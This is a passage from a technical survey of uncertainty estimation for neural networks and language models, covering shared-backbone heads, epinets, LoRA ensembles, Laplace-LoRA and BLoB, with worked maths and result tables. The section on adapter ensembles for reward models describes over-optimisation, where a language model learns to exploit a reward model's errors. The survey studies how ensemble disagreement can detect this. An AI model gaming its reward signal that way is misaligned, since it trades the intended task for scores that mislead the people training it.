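Every Bayesian neural network fits this definition, with z as the random numbers that generate its weights, but not every model that fits it is a Bayesian version of the original network. For example, if a network can represent only straight lines through the origin, adding a random constant gives lines that no setting of its weights could produce. A large enough add-on network could imitate a full ensemble, but this doesn't show that a small one on frozen features could. The extra freedom also means there is no posterior over the original weights to compare against, so only test data can show whether the spread of the predictions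 is right.

### Several heads on shared features

The simplest design puts K heads on one backbone. We write φ for the backbone's features because z now stands for the index, which here is the head's number k. Head k computes its own prediction gₖ(φ), and all the heads share one pass through the backbone.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) built a reward model this way in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, and *RewardUQ* includes the same design in its comparison. They first trained all of Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, with a single head on about 50,000 pairs of answers, which took 51 hours on four graphics processors. They then attached nine more heads, froze everything else and trained the ten heads, which have 2,048 weights each, for 7 hours. The ensemble takes up 9.3 GB on disk, compared with about 90 GB for ten separate models.

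Heads that add little computation also make larger ensembles practical, and ensemble size can matter a good deal. Banerjee and colleagues simulated an algorithm that used the variance between ensemble members to discount unreliable rewards. It ended up worse than its starting point 0.8% of the time with the exact variances, 1.0% with variances estimated from 20 members, and 5.2% with variances estimated from three. Ignoring the variance gave 3.4%, so using the three-member estimate was worse than using none. However, the simulated members were independent of one another, and heads on one backbone may not be.

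Such heads tend to become more alike, and training them on the error of their averaged prediction, which is the one people will use, makes this worse. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that averaging the probabilities during training left the ensemble with about the same loss as a single network. *Multi-Head Multi-Loss Model Calibration* (2023) derives why this happens. Each head receives its usual gradient, scaled by its share of the total probability that the heads give to the right answer. Heads that make the same prediction therefore receive the same gradient, so they stay alike.

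Banerjee and colleagues avoided this by giving each head a separate loss. But the heads still share the same features, labels and objective, and *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) points out that they can therefore learn similar functions even when their weights differ. It adds a training term that encourages heads to behave differently away from familiar data. With linear heads, fixed features and a small penalty on large weights, for example, the loss has a single minimum, so all K heads become identical if trained for long enough, and any remaining disagreement comes from stopping early.

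Early stopping probably explains some of the disagreement in the Gemma ensemble. On four test sets, the ten heads' scores for the same answer, on a scale from 1 to 20, had an average variance of 4.2 to 5.6. Comparisons depend on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, and the average variance of that difference was 2.37 on chat questions and only 0.09 on reasoning questions. With the paper's listed optimiser, learning rate and number of steps, training could move each weight by only about 0.01. That is no larger than a typical random starting weight, so the heads may still differ largely because of their different starting weights.

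### Keeping the heads apart

Differences between heads' random starting weights can be useful. Training changes a linear head only along the directions of the training features, so two heads keep their initial differences in directions the data never covered, which is where they should disagree. The usual penalty on large weights slowly pulls every head towards zero in those directions, so the heads end up agreeing where the data provides the least information. Pulling each head towards its own random starting weights instead avoids this.

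Random starts produce hardly any disagreement where data are plentiful but noisy. For that, each head needs a slightly different version of the data. In regression, one can add fresh random noise to the training answers for each head. Head k then minimises

Σᵢ (tᵢ + εᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)²/σ² + ‖w − w₀‖²/τ²

where Σᵢ is a sum over the training examples, εᵢ is the added noise with variance σ², and w₀ is the head's starting point, drawn from the prior with variance τ². The solution is

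w = Σ[ Σᵢ (tᵢ + εᵢ)φᵢ/σ² + w₀/τ² ]

where the first Σ is the posterior covariance matrix of the Bayesian last layer. Averaged over the random draws, w equals the posterior mean. The random terms in the brackets have covariance Σ⁻¹, so w has covariance Σ·Σ⁻¹·Σ = Σ. Each head is thus an exact random draw from the Bayesian posterior.

The earlier example, with 50 training inputs that have features (1, 1) and with σ = τ = 1, shows what each source of randomness contributes. The table gives the standard deviation of the heads' outputs.

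| Source of randomness | Familiar input (1, 1) | Unfamiliar input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts with a pull back to them | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| Noise on the training answers | 0.14 | 0 |
| Both | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| Exact Bayesian answer | 0.14 | 1.41 |

This procedure is unnecessary for linear heads, which have an exact formula. It is useful because engineers can apply it unchanged to heads with hidden layers, which have no exact formula. However, the proof doesn't hold for those heads.

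Adding noise to class labels makes little sense, so classifiers use random subsets of the examples instead. *HumanoidNDM* (2026), which predicts the movements of humanoid robots, does something similar for numerical predictions by putting several heads on a shared trunk and giving each head a different random selection from every training batch. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made full ensembles worse. Their networks already differed in all their layers, so they had less to gain from resampling than heads on one backbone, which have few other sources of variety.

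A further remedy adds a fixed random network to each head:

fₖ(x) = gₖ(φ) + βpₖ(φ)

Here pₖ has random weights that never change, β sets its scale, and training adjusts only gₖ. Suppose the correct output for a training example is 1.0 and the fixed part gives 0.7 in one head and −0.4 in another. The trained parts must learn 0.3 and 1.4 for both heads to give the right answer. On an unfamiliar input, they have not learned to cancel the fixed parts, so the heads disagree. Osband and two co-authors introduced this method in 2018 as "randomized prior functions". For a linear head, the method is the same as pulling the weights back to their starting values, where w₀ corresponds to the fixed network.

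The method relies on the trained parts not cancelling the fixed parts over too wide a range of inputs. Like the Bayesian last layer, it also depends on the backbone's features. If an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, the heads agree equally closely on both.

### The epinet

Instead of training K separate heads, one can train a single small network that takes z as an input and so stands in for a whole continuous family of heads. This is the epinet. The index z is now a list of random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the output is

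f(x, z) = μ(x) + L(φ(x), z) + P(φ(x), z)

The first term, μ(x), is the ordinary output of the base network. L is the learned part of the epinet, and P is a fixed random part that does the same job as pₖ. For each class, L has the form

L(φ, z) = A(φ, z)ᵀz

where A is a small network whose output is a list as long as z. If A didn't depend on z, the epinet would add a Gaussian random number whose standard deviation is the length of A. If A were also linear in φ, L would amount to a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights, as in the previous approach. Hidden units and the dependence on z allow more complicated shapes.

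The epinet uses the backbone's features but never changes them. Training treats φ(x) as a constant when computing the epinet's updates, an operation called a stop gradient. This makes no difference when the backbone is frozen. When the base network and the epinet train together, it prevents the epinet's errors from altering the features. Osband and colleagues found that models trained this way performed well on new data more reliably.

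Each training step draws a batch of examples and a few random values of z, computes f(x, z) for each combination, averages the ordinary log-loss over all of them, and updates L while keeping P fixed. A prediction takes one pass through the base network and many low-compute passes through the epinet, one for each new z.

A loss on single predictions can produce good joint predictions because each z gives a complete function. For a fixed z, P is one random function, and L learns to correct it wherever there are labels, so their sum fits the data. A different z gives another function that fits. Predictions made with the same z for several inputs therefore come from the same function.

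Osband and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, the distribution of the functions approaches the true Bayesian posterior as the list z grows longer. Each training example i has a random direction cᵢ, and training adds noise σcᵢᵀz to its answer. When z is long, random directions are almost at right angles, so the noise on different examples is almost independent, as in the calculation for separate heads. A version for classification leaves out example i whenever cᵢᵀz falls below a threshold, so each z has its own subset of the data. Osband and colleagues describe the theorem as a sanity check, and it doesn't cover the networks people use in practice.

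The designer chooses P, and a poor choice can harm joint predictions. On synthetic problems, they got worse when the scale of P was too small or too large, and on photographs they got worse quickly when it was too large. This is the familiar difficulty of choosing a Bayesian prior. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses an epinet to learn from a fixed set of past decisions, also depends on P to supply the uncertainty that keeps the system cautious where data are sparse. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) adds an epinet to BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, to pick out the sentences most worth labelling.

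### Tests on photographs

Osband and colleagues' best-known result appeared in a 2022 revision of their paper. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers that come in several depths. The epinet had 50 hidden units and a z of length 30. They trained it on a frozen ResNet for 9 passes through the data, whereas the ResNet itself had needed 90. Their baseline was an ensemble of 100 separately trained copies of the 50-layer ResNet. The ResNet with its epinet achieved a much better joint log-loss than this ensemble, with fewer parameters in total than two ensemble members. Even with a thousand values of z per prediction, the epinet accounted for less than half of the computation.

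The epinet barely changed accuracy or the log-loss of single predictions. This is consistent with the group's argument, since they claim an advantage only on joint predictions. The whole result therefore depends on how they evaluated joint predictions.

The labels of ten random photographs are almost independent, so an ordinary batch would reveal little about joint predictions. The researchers instead took two photographs at a time and drew ten inputs from them, with repeats. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 70%, and a batch contains five copies of one photograph. If the model's predictions for the copies are independent, its joint log-loss on them is 5 × 0.357 = 1.78. If 70% of the z values give the right label almost 100% and the rest give it almost nothing, the joint log-loss is about 0.357. Copies of one photograph always have the same label in this test, so a model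 does best by treating all its uncertainty as epistemic. Sharpening the epinet's probabilities after training improved its joint log-loss more than anything else, which fits this explanation.

A model could do well on this test by detecting exact copies, so the researchers repeated it with a random crop and flip of each copy. The ranking stayed the same, which rules out simple copy detection. The test still doesn't show whether the epinet links its errors correctly across different photographs, such as those of two dogs of the same rare breed.

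The epinet in this comparison also had fixed random networks, which the ImageNet ensemble lacked, though on synthetic problems the epinet also did well against ensembles that had them. Another single-network method, which learns a separate noise level for each input, nearly matched the 100-member ensemble on joint log-loss, so a full plain ensemble evidently wasn't very hard to match on this measure.

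In this experiment, P also included 30 small image networks that, unlike the learned part of the epinet, took the photograph itself as input. Part of the epinet's variation therefore bypassed the backbone, so two images with the same ResNet features could still get different random outputs. A language model would need a different kind of network for this, and the small heads and epinets that researchers attach to language models usually take only the backbone's features as input.

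*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) tested the same trained models on images unlike the training set. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a 50-layer ResNet misclassified them, ImageNet-C contains images with artificial damage such as noise, and ImageNet-O contains images of objects outside the 1,000 classes. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, the epinet again had a far better joint log-loss than its base network or an ensemble of up to 30 ResNets. On the usual measures, it improved only slightly on its base network, if at all. It classified fewer than 10% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, and the paper describes epinets as "far from the complete solution".

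The ImageNet-O result is more troubling for a method meant to reveal a lack of knowledge. When the researchers used low confidence to pick out the unfamiliar objects, the epinet did little better than chance. The base network and the ensemble did worse, and were on average more confident about unfamiliar objects than familiar ones. The test used the probability of the top class after averaging over z and ignored how much that probability varied with z, so it may have missed some of the epinet's information. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models need a stronger prior that allows for unfamiliar inputs.

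The comparison with the ensemble is also not fully direct, because the ensembles grew by adding 50-layer networks while the epinets grew by using a deeper base network. ImageNet-A was built specifically to make 50-layer ResNets fail, which puts an ensemble of them at a disadvantage.

### Learning what people prefer

The strongest recent evidence comes from training language models on preferences, where uncertainty can affect what the system does next. Banerjee and colleagues used uncertainty to protect a model against errors in its reward signal. They attached twenty heads to a language model with about a billion weights and trained the backbone along with the heads. One head supplied the reward and the other nineteen supplied a variance. The training signal was the reward relative to other answers, divided by that variance.

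They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model, and judged the results with a separate reward model. With the tightest limit on how far training could move the model, ordinary training had a 28% chance of making it worse, and dividing by the variance cut this to 7%. With the loosest limit, the figures were 64% and 5%. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the chance fell much less, from 16% to 15% at the tightest limit and from 38% to 25% at the loosest. The more common approach of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the reward hardly helped either model. The heads agreed with human choices in only 58.6% of held-out comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, so they were weak reward models with a lot of error to guard against.

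*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide which answers people should compare. Its system starts from a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, which serves as both the language model being trained and the backbone of the reward model. The reward model adds an ordinary reward head, 100 fixed random networks and 100 trained networks to that backbone. An index z, which runs from 0 to 100, selects the ordinary head at zero. At any other value it selects one fixed network and one trained network, whose outputs are added together. The head and the 200 networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

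For each question, the language model writes sixteen answers. Each of the 100 pairs of networks gives a probability that a person would prefer one answer to another, and the system picks the two answers for which these probabilities vary most. An offset that raises both answers' rewards equally has no effect, because the system uses the variance of the preference. In one example, the question was whether a comment was positive or negative. The probabilities varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

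After each batch of 64 comparisons, the system first updates the ordinary reward head and the backbone together. It then freezes the backbone and updates each of the 100 trained networks separately. The backbone therefore changes throughout the experiment, but only through its joint updates with the ordinary head, and the fixed networks never change.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched standard offline training with 200,000. In offline training, the original language model writes all the answers, and the researchers train a reward model once and then use it to train the language model. The tenfold reduction in comparisons therefore comes partly from using uncertainty and partly from training online, in which the language model improves after every batch and the next comparisons use its latest answers.

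To separate the effect of uncertainty from that of online training, Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version without uncertainty, which chose two of the sixteen answers at random. It clearly beat offline training, and the version with uncertainty did better still. The difference between the two online versions is the best measure of what the extra networks contribute, but the paper only plots the two curves and doesn't give a multiple for the gap. The tenfold figure overstates the benefit of uncertainty because it includes the gain from online training. Both online versions also needed a small positive constant in the training signal to keep performance from eventually collapsing.

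The paper's 1,000-fold saving in comparisons is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both, predicting that their system would do as well with 1 million comparisons as offline training would with 1 billion. The experiment had 200,000 training questions with one comparison each, so the prediction assumes the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as much data as the experiment had.

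A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model that Google had trained on human feedback, simulated all the human choices in the comparisons. It also judged the final results, so the experiment measured how quickly the system learned the reward model's preferences. Real people may be less consistent and may value things that the reward model doesn't capture.

The experiment didn't include an ensemble of separately trained reward models, so it can't show whether using different backbones would have led to better comparisons. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work. In their current design, all 200 extra networks take the same features as input, so a comparison between two answers with identical features has zero variance, as it would with a Bayesian last layer. The system will not choose that comparison while any other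 has positive variance.

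## The case for small weight changes throughout the network

Last-layer methods and small heads usually keep the backbone's final features fixed, while low-rank adapters act earlier in the network. In a language model, Yang and colleagues attach adapters to the output layer and to two matrices in every attention layer, where the network determines which earlier words influence the processing of each word. Changing the attention adapters changes the final features. Supporters therefore argue that averaging over adapters accounts for some of the uncertainty inside the backbone, while adding only a few million weights to a model with billions.

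A toy network shows how varying earlier weights can separate inputs that varying only the last layer cannot. It computes one feature, z = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, and multiplies it by a last-layer weight w. After training, v₁ and v₂ are both 1, so the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give z = 1. If only w varies, the two outputs are equal in every draw. If v₁ and v₂ also vary, independently and with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two features differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the outputs can differ too. In a reward model, varying the earlier weights could likewise separate the scores of a correct answer and a flattering one whose final features are identical under the trained weights.

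### Rescaling one shared set of weights

The idea is older than adapters for language models. BatchEnsemble, which Yeming Wen, Dustin Tran and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2020, gives each member i two vectors per layer and multiplies them into the shared weight matrix W:

Wᵢ = W ∘ rᵢsᵢᵀ

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the weight in row p and column q is multiplied by the p-th entry of rᵢ and the q-th entry of sᵢ. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each member adds 8,192 weights to nearly 16.8 million shared ones. Nobody has to build the matrix Wᵢ, because

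Wᵢx = rᵢ ∘ W(sᵢ ∘ x)

Each member rescales the layer's inputs, applies the shared matrix and rescales the outputs, so all the members can run in one batch.

Rescaling the rows and columns of a weight matrix can produce only a limited set of changes. Suppose a matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Multiplying its rows by r = (1, 2) and its columns by s = (1, 0.5) gives new rows (1, 1) and (6, 4). In both matrices, the product of the diagonal entries is two-thirds of the product of the other two, and no choice of non-zero r and s can change that ratio. In a ReLU network, some rescalings have no effect, because doubling a unit's output and halving the next layer's weights on that output leaves the function unchanged.

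In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026), Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues tested how much the members differ. They trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is closely related to mutual information and is zero when all members give the same probabilities. One baseline was dropout, which makes several predictions with one network by switching off random units each time.

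| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Disagreement on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | – | – |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Separately trained networks | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.037 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble was almost indistinguishable from a single network, even on the unfamiliar house numbers. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, its four members hardly ever gave different answers, and their weight vectors pointed in almost the same direction.

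Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small share of the weight settings open to separate networks. The proof is limited as an explanation, because every low-rank method has the same property, including adapters that fine-tune language models very successfully. The experiment is stronger evidence, but it used smaller networks than the original BatchEnsemble work and trained them for 75 passes through the data. The original work reported better results with wider and deeper networks trained for 250 to 375 passes, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the discrepancy largely to scale. The original work did not measure disagreement between ensemble members, so it is unclear whether its members differed or the larger networks were simply better.

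### Several adapters on one language model

A low-rank adapter adds to the shared matrix instead of rescaling it. In *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) trained five adapters of rank 8 on LLaMA-13b, an open language model from Meta with 13 billion weights. The model takes up 25 GB on disk and each adapter takes up 30 MB, so all five add 0.6% to the storage. Swapping one adapter for another takes about a tenth of a second, while loading the whole model takes six seconds.

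The members all start as the same function, because the usual initialization fills A with random numbers and B with zeros, which makes BA zero and leaves the pretrained model unchanged. If a layer has input a, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, then the gradient for B is g(Aa)ᵀ. Members with different A matrices therefore diverge, because they update B differently even on the same example. The gradient for A is Bᵀgaᵀ, which stays at zero until B changes.

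Members also differ if they are trained on the same examples in different orders. Wang and colleagues tested the two sources of randomness separately on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, by fixing one and varying the other. Each was enough to make averaging worthwhile, but the order of the data contributed more. With networks trained from scratch, researchers usually find that the starting weights matter most. Adapters lack most of that variety because all members share the same pretrained weights.

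The ensemble was usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter, and its gains were much larger than dropout's. Wang and colleagues also compared it with an ensemble of models with only the last layer fine-tuned. The table also includes the negative log-likelihood of a model that gives every option the same probability.

| Test | Training examples | Accuracy, adapters / last layer | Negative log-likelihood, adapters / last layer | Equal probabilities |
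|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% / 52% | 0.58 / 1.25 | 1.61 |
| School science, easy | 2,249 | 86% / 72% | 0.92 / 0.79 | 1.39 |
| School science, hard | 1,119 | 69% / 48% | 1.46 / 1.30 | 1.39 |
| Science and maths exams | 411 | 41% / 32% | 4.04 / 1.72 | 1.39 |

Adapters throughout the network clearly learned the tasks better, but their probabilities could be badly overconfident. On the exam questions, which had only 411 training examples, the five-adapter ensemble's probabilities scored far worse than assigning equal probability to every answer. Averaging over weights should help most when data are scarce, but it doesn't correct errors that all five adapters make with high confidence.

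A strong pull towards the pretrained model did help. Wang and colleagues shrank B by between 0.5% and 5% at every step, compared with 0.00005% under the software's default setting. This stopped the explosion in negative log-likelihood, and combining it with an ensemble consistently gave the best score on that measure, though usually with some loss of accuracy. The pull also brings the ensemble members closer together. Two other ways of staying near the pretrained model, stopping early and penalising changes in output probabilities, could remove the ensemble's benefit entirely when applied strongly.

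### Remedies for adapters that agree too much

Too much agreement among ensemble members is especially harmful in reward models. A language model trained against a learned reward improves at first, then gets worse as it learns to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Developers call this over-optimisation. If the members of a reward ensemble disagreed about such answers, their disagreement could serve as a warning.

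Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that five ordinary adapters gave a poor warning. Their disagreement rose quickly as soon as the language model began to move away from its starting point, so it was already high for good answers and did little to distinguish them from over-optimised ones. The researchers suspected that the adapters were too alike. They stacked the five A matrices on top of one another into one tall matrix 𝐀 and rewarded a large value of

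‖𝐀‖* / ‖𝐀‖_F

during training. The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. The denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares, which prevents the ratio from growing just because the weights do. Suppose each of two members has a single row. If both rows are (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1, and the ratio rises to 1.41.

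With Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, the reward model's accuracy was 68.5% after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, 71.0% with five plain adapters, and 72.0% when the extra term was added. With a model of about 330 million weights, the extra term did not change accuracy, but it made disagreement rise more gradually as the language model drifted, which is more useful as a warning.

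The ratio is an indirect measure of diversity. It starts close to its maximum because a few dozen random rows in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so the term probably works mainly by stopping training from pulling the rows together. The ratio also doesn't depend on B or the data, so two adapters could score well and still rank every answer the same way. Even with the diverse adapters, training on their average reward led to over-optimisation. This disappeared only when Zhai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the reward, in a summarisation task judged by another reward model.

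Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, published in May 2026, used the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Their system is an ensemble of language models that searches for high-scoring outputs, such as stable proteins or working computer programs. Each member has its own adapter on the final output matrix,

hᵢ = Wx + BᵢAᵢx

and all the members train a common backbone at the same time. If everything learns at the same speed, the common part can do most of the learning before the members have separated. Menet and colleagues therefore give the adapters a learning rate 10 to 100 times that of the backbone. In the best runs, the members' disagreement came close to its maximum within the first 5% of training and then slowly declined as they converged on good solutions.

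Each member also had its own random weighting of the data. For every member, a new output counts zero times with a probability of 37%, once with 37%, and twice or more with 26%. Without these weights, the members differed less. Raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 increased diversity, but using more than eight members brought little further gain. Sixteen members took 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than one. The adapters sit only on the last layer, so this low overhead does not carry over to adapters at every depth.

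Raising the learning rate can increase the ensemble's disagreement, so that disagreement may not measure ignorance. To check, Menet and colleagues correlated the ensemble's variance with its squared error on three drug-design tasks. The correlations were between 0.47 and 0.50, which is good because even a perfect Gaussian forecast could not exceed 0.577. Individual errors are random even when their variance is known exactly. Another experiment tested whether the fast adapters alone explain the benefit. A single model with an equally fast adapter learned to pass the programming tests it could see but did worse on hidden ones, whereas the ensemble's improvement carried over to the hidden tests.

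Adding a correction may itself be part of the problem. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoMETab*, also from May 2026, compared an additive ensemble with a multiplicative one of the same rank and size:

additive: Wₖ = W + AₖBₖᵀ

multiplicative: Wₖ = W ∘ (1 + AₖBₖᵀ)

Here 1 is a matrix of ones. From rank 2 upwards, the multiplicative version includes every BatchEnsemble as a special case. On three tabular datasets, the additive members soon became similar and stayed that way through 200 passes, while the multiplicative members kept much more of their variety. The starting scale of the random factors mattered as much as the rank. With a small scale, members disagreed on at most about 1% of cases at any rank, but with larger scales they disagreed on 5–6% of cases in one dataset and 14–17% in another.

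This result looks discouraging for standard language-model adapters, which are additive, but it may not carry over to them. Choi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, with W changing along with the members, and a frozen backbone may behave differently. The additive and multiplicative versions also used the same settings, but their changes differed in size because a multiplicative change is relative to the weight it acts on. More variety did not reliably improve predictions, and the best rank and scale depended on the dataset.

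### A Gaussian around a trained adapter

Instead of training several adapters, one can train a single adapter and estimate how much its weights could vary. Laplace-LoRA, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced, leaves fine-tuning exactly as it is. Afterwards it places a Gaussian with covariance Σ around the trained adapter weights, with the width again set by the curvature of the loss. The raw scores for the answer options, called logits, are a complicated function of those weights, so the method uses the same linear approximation as Wilson and colleagues. Its matrix J records how much each logit changes when each adapter weight changes slightly. The logits are then Gaussian too, centred on the trained model's values, with covariance

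Λ = JΣJᵀ

With one output and only last-layer weights, J is the feature vector z, and the variance becomes zᵀΣz. With adapters at every depth, J also depends on what happens in the early layers, so two inputs with identical final features can have different variances. A four-choice question has a 4 × 4 matrix Λ, and drawing thousands of logits from it takes almost no time. Most of the computing time goes to J, which requires derivatives for every new question.

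With 6 million adapter weights, the full Σ would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues treat each A and each B as a separate layer and build its curvature from two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer 4,096 wide, one of these matrices would be as large as the frozen weight matrix, so they compress it. The procedure increased fine-tuning memory by 1% to 5%. A simpler version that ignored all correlations between weights did not give consistent improvements.

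The method was tested on Llama-2-7B, and the table shows negative log-likelihood after 5,000 training steps. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fits a sentence. OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions.

| Test | Ordinary adapter | Three adapters | Laplace, output layer only | Laplace, all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 3.15 | 2.46 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
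| WinoGrande, medium | 1.51 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| School science, hard | 3.28 | 2.32 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

Accuracy barely changed, so nearly all the improvement came from lower confidence. On the small WinoGrande set, the calibration error fell from 0.312 to 0.021.

A further experiment in the same paper weakens the apparently strong evidence in the last two columns for including all depths. In the runs above, Yang and colleagues set the width of the prior with a formula based on the training data alone. They then held back a fifth of the training data, used it to choose the width, and took the checkpoint that was most accurate on it. With this setup, the output-layer version scored 0.68, 0.56, 0.94 and 0.66 on the four tests, and the version with all adapters scored 0.66, 0.55, 0.86 and 0.62. On the medium WinoGrande set, the ordinary adapter was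 worse than before, at 2.43, so a better starting point can't explain the output layer's improvement there. Much of the apparent advantage of including all depths must have come from how the formula set the prior. The remaining advantage is small but consistent, which fits fairly well with Wilson and colleagues' finding that the last layer was usually sufficient around a single trained network.

Laplace-LoRA also reduced overconfidence on unfamiliar subjects, though not enough. In the runs that used the formula, it lowered the negative log-likelihood of a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA from 2.12 to 1.74 on law questions, which is still worse than the 1.39 the model would have scored by giving all four options equal probabilities.

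### Learning the spread while training

Laplace-LoRA can only describe the neighbourhood of whatever adapter ordinary training happens to find. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, argue that the centre and the spread should be learned together. They give every entry of A its own Gaussian and keep B as a point estimate:

Aᵢⱼ ~ N(Mᵢⱼ, Ωᵢⱼ²)

Training adjusts B, the means M and the standard deviations Ω together. As with the variational last layer, the objective is the average fit over draws of A, minus a KL term that keeps the spread from shrinking to zero. B starts at zero, and the researchers found that randomness in both matrices would disturb early training too much. Sampling only A also halves the extra memory.

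This example draws rank-1 adapters for a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The frozen matrix W₀ is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and B is the column (1, −0.5). The entries of A have means (0.4, 0.2) and standard deviations (0.3, 0.2), and the input is a = (1, 2). Each draw takes two standard Gaussian numbers, multiplies them by the standard deviations and adds the means. The table uses round numbers for three possible draws.

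| Gaussian numbers | A | Rows of BA | Output W₀a + BAa |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (0.7, 0.0) | (0.7, 0.0), (−0.35, 0.0) | (1.70, 1.65) |
| (−1, 1) | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.4), (−0.05, −0.2) | (1.90, 1.55) |
| (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.4), (−0.35, −0.2) | (2.50, 1.25) |

Over many draws, Aa has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of √(0.3² × 1² + 0.2² × 2²) = 0.5. The outputs average (1.8, 1.6), with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25. The second output plus half the first is always 2.5, because the noise only moves the output along B. Similarly, a rank-8 adapter in a layer with 4,096 outputs produces variation in only eight directions. Later layers transform that variation and add their own, so the final predictions can still differ in complicated ways.

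Each prediction is the average of the probabilities from ten such draws, each applied to every adapted layer at once. The next table gives the results on the harder school science questions, again with Llama-2-7B. "Means only" is the BLoB adapter with A set to M and no averaging.

| Measure | Ordinary adapter | Three adapters | BLoB, means only | BLoB, ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.1% | 66.2% | 70.8% | 68.8% |
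| Calibration error | 0.290 | 0.292 | 0.206 | 0.096 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.85 | 2.46 | 1.19 | 0.78 |

Training with noise produced 80% of BLoB's improvement in negative log-likelihood before any averaging, and 89% on the small WinoGrande set. Averaging produced more than half of the improvement in calibration error on both tests, but a good part of BLoB's benefit comes from training a better single adapter.

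BLoB's advantage shrank on unfamiliar material. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, its negative log-likelihood was 1.38 on college chemistry and 1.46 on college physics, worse than the 1.28 and 1.39 achieved by three separate adapters. Wang and colleagues also note that they tested BLoB only on questions with fixed answer choices and that using it to generate text needs more work.

### Fewer random numbers, or no extra training

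ScalaBL makes far fewer numbers random. It places a vector s of r numbers between the two adapter matrices and gives only that vector a Gaussian distribution:

ΔW = B diag(s) A, with s ~ N(μ, diag(σ²))

Training optimizes μ and σ together with A and B. In a model with 32 layers and two adapted matrices per layer, rank 8 gives 512 random numbers in total, so the distribution adds almost nothing to the size of the adapter and suits very large models.

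However, s can only strengthen or weaken the r patterns that A and B contain. In the worked example, the input (1, −2) is at right angles to the means (0.4, 0.2). If A were fixed at those values, as it is in ScalaBL, Aa would be zero whatever s was, and this layer would contribute no uncertainty. Under BLoB, Aa would still have a standard deviation of 0.5. This restriction matters most for unfamiliar inputs, where uncertainty is most needed, because they may well lie in directions that the trained adapter maps close to zero.

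Training-Free Bayesianization starts from a finished adapter and adds noise of a single size σ:

W = W₀ + BA + σUE

E is a matrix of standard Gaussian entries, and U has orthogonal columns that span the column space of B. The method searches for the largest σ that raises the average loss on a set of examples by at most a chosen tolerance ε. It needs no gradients, so anyone can apply it to an adapter someone else trained.

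The reasoning resembles that behind the Laplace approximation. If the weights can move far without making the fit much worse, the data have not determined them precisely. But the search adjusts only one number, σ. When the loss is roughly quadratic, the largest acceptable σ² is 2ε divided by the sum of the curvatures in all directions that receive noise. A few sharply curved directions dominate that sum and keep σ small everywhere, including in the flat directions where a posterior would be wide. The spread also depends on ε, which the user chooses.

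### Two designs from 2026

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both A and B random but control each through a much smaller matrix U:

A = T₁UT₂ + λ × noise

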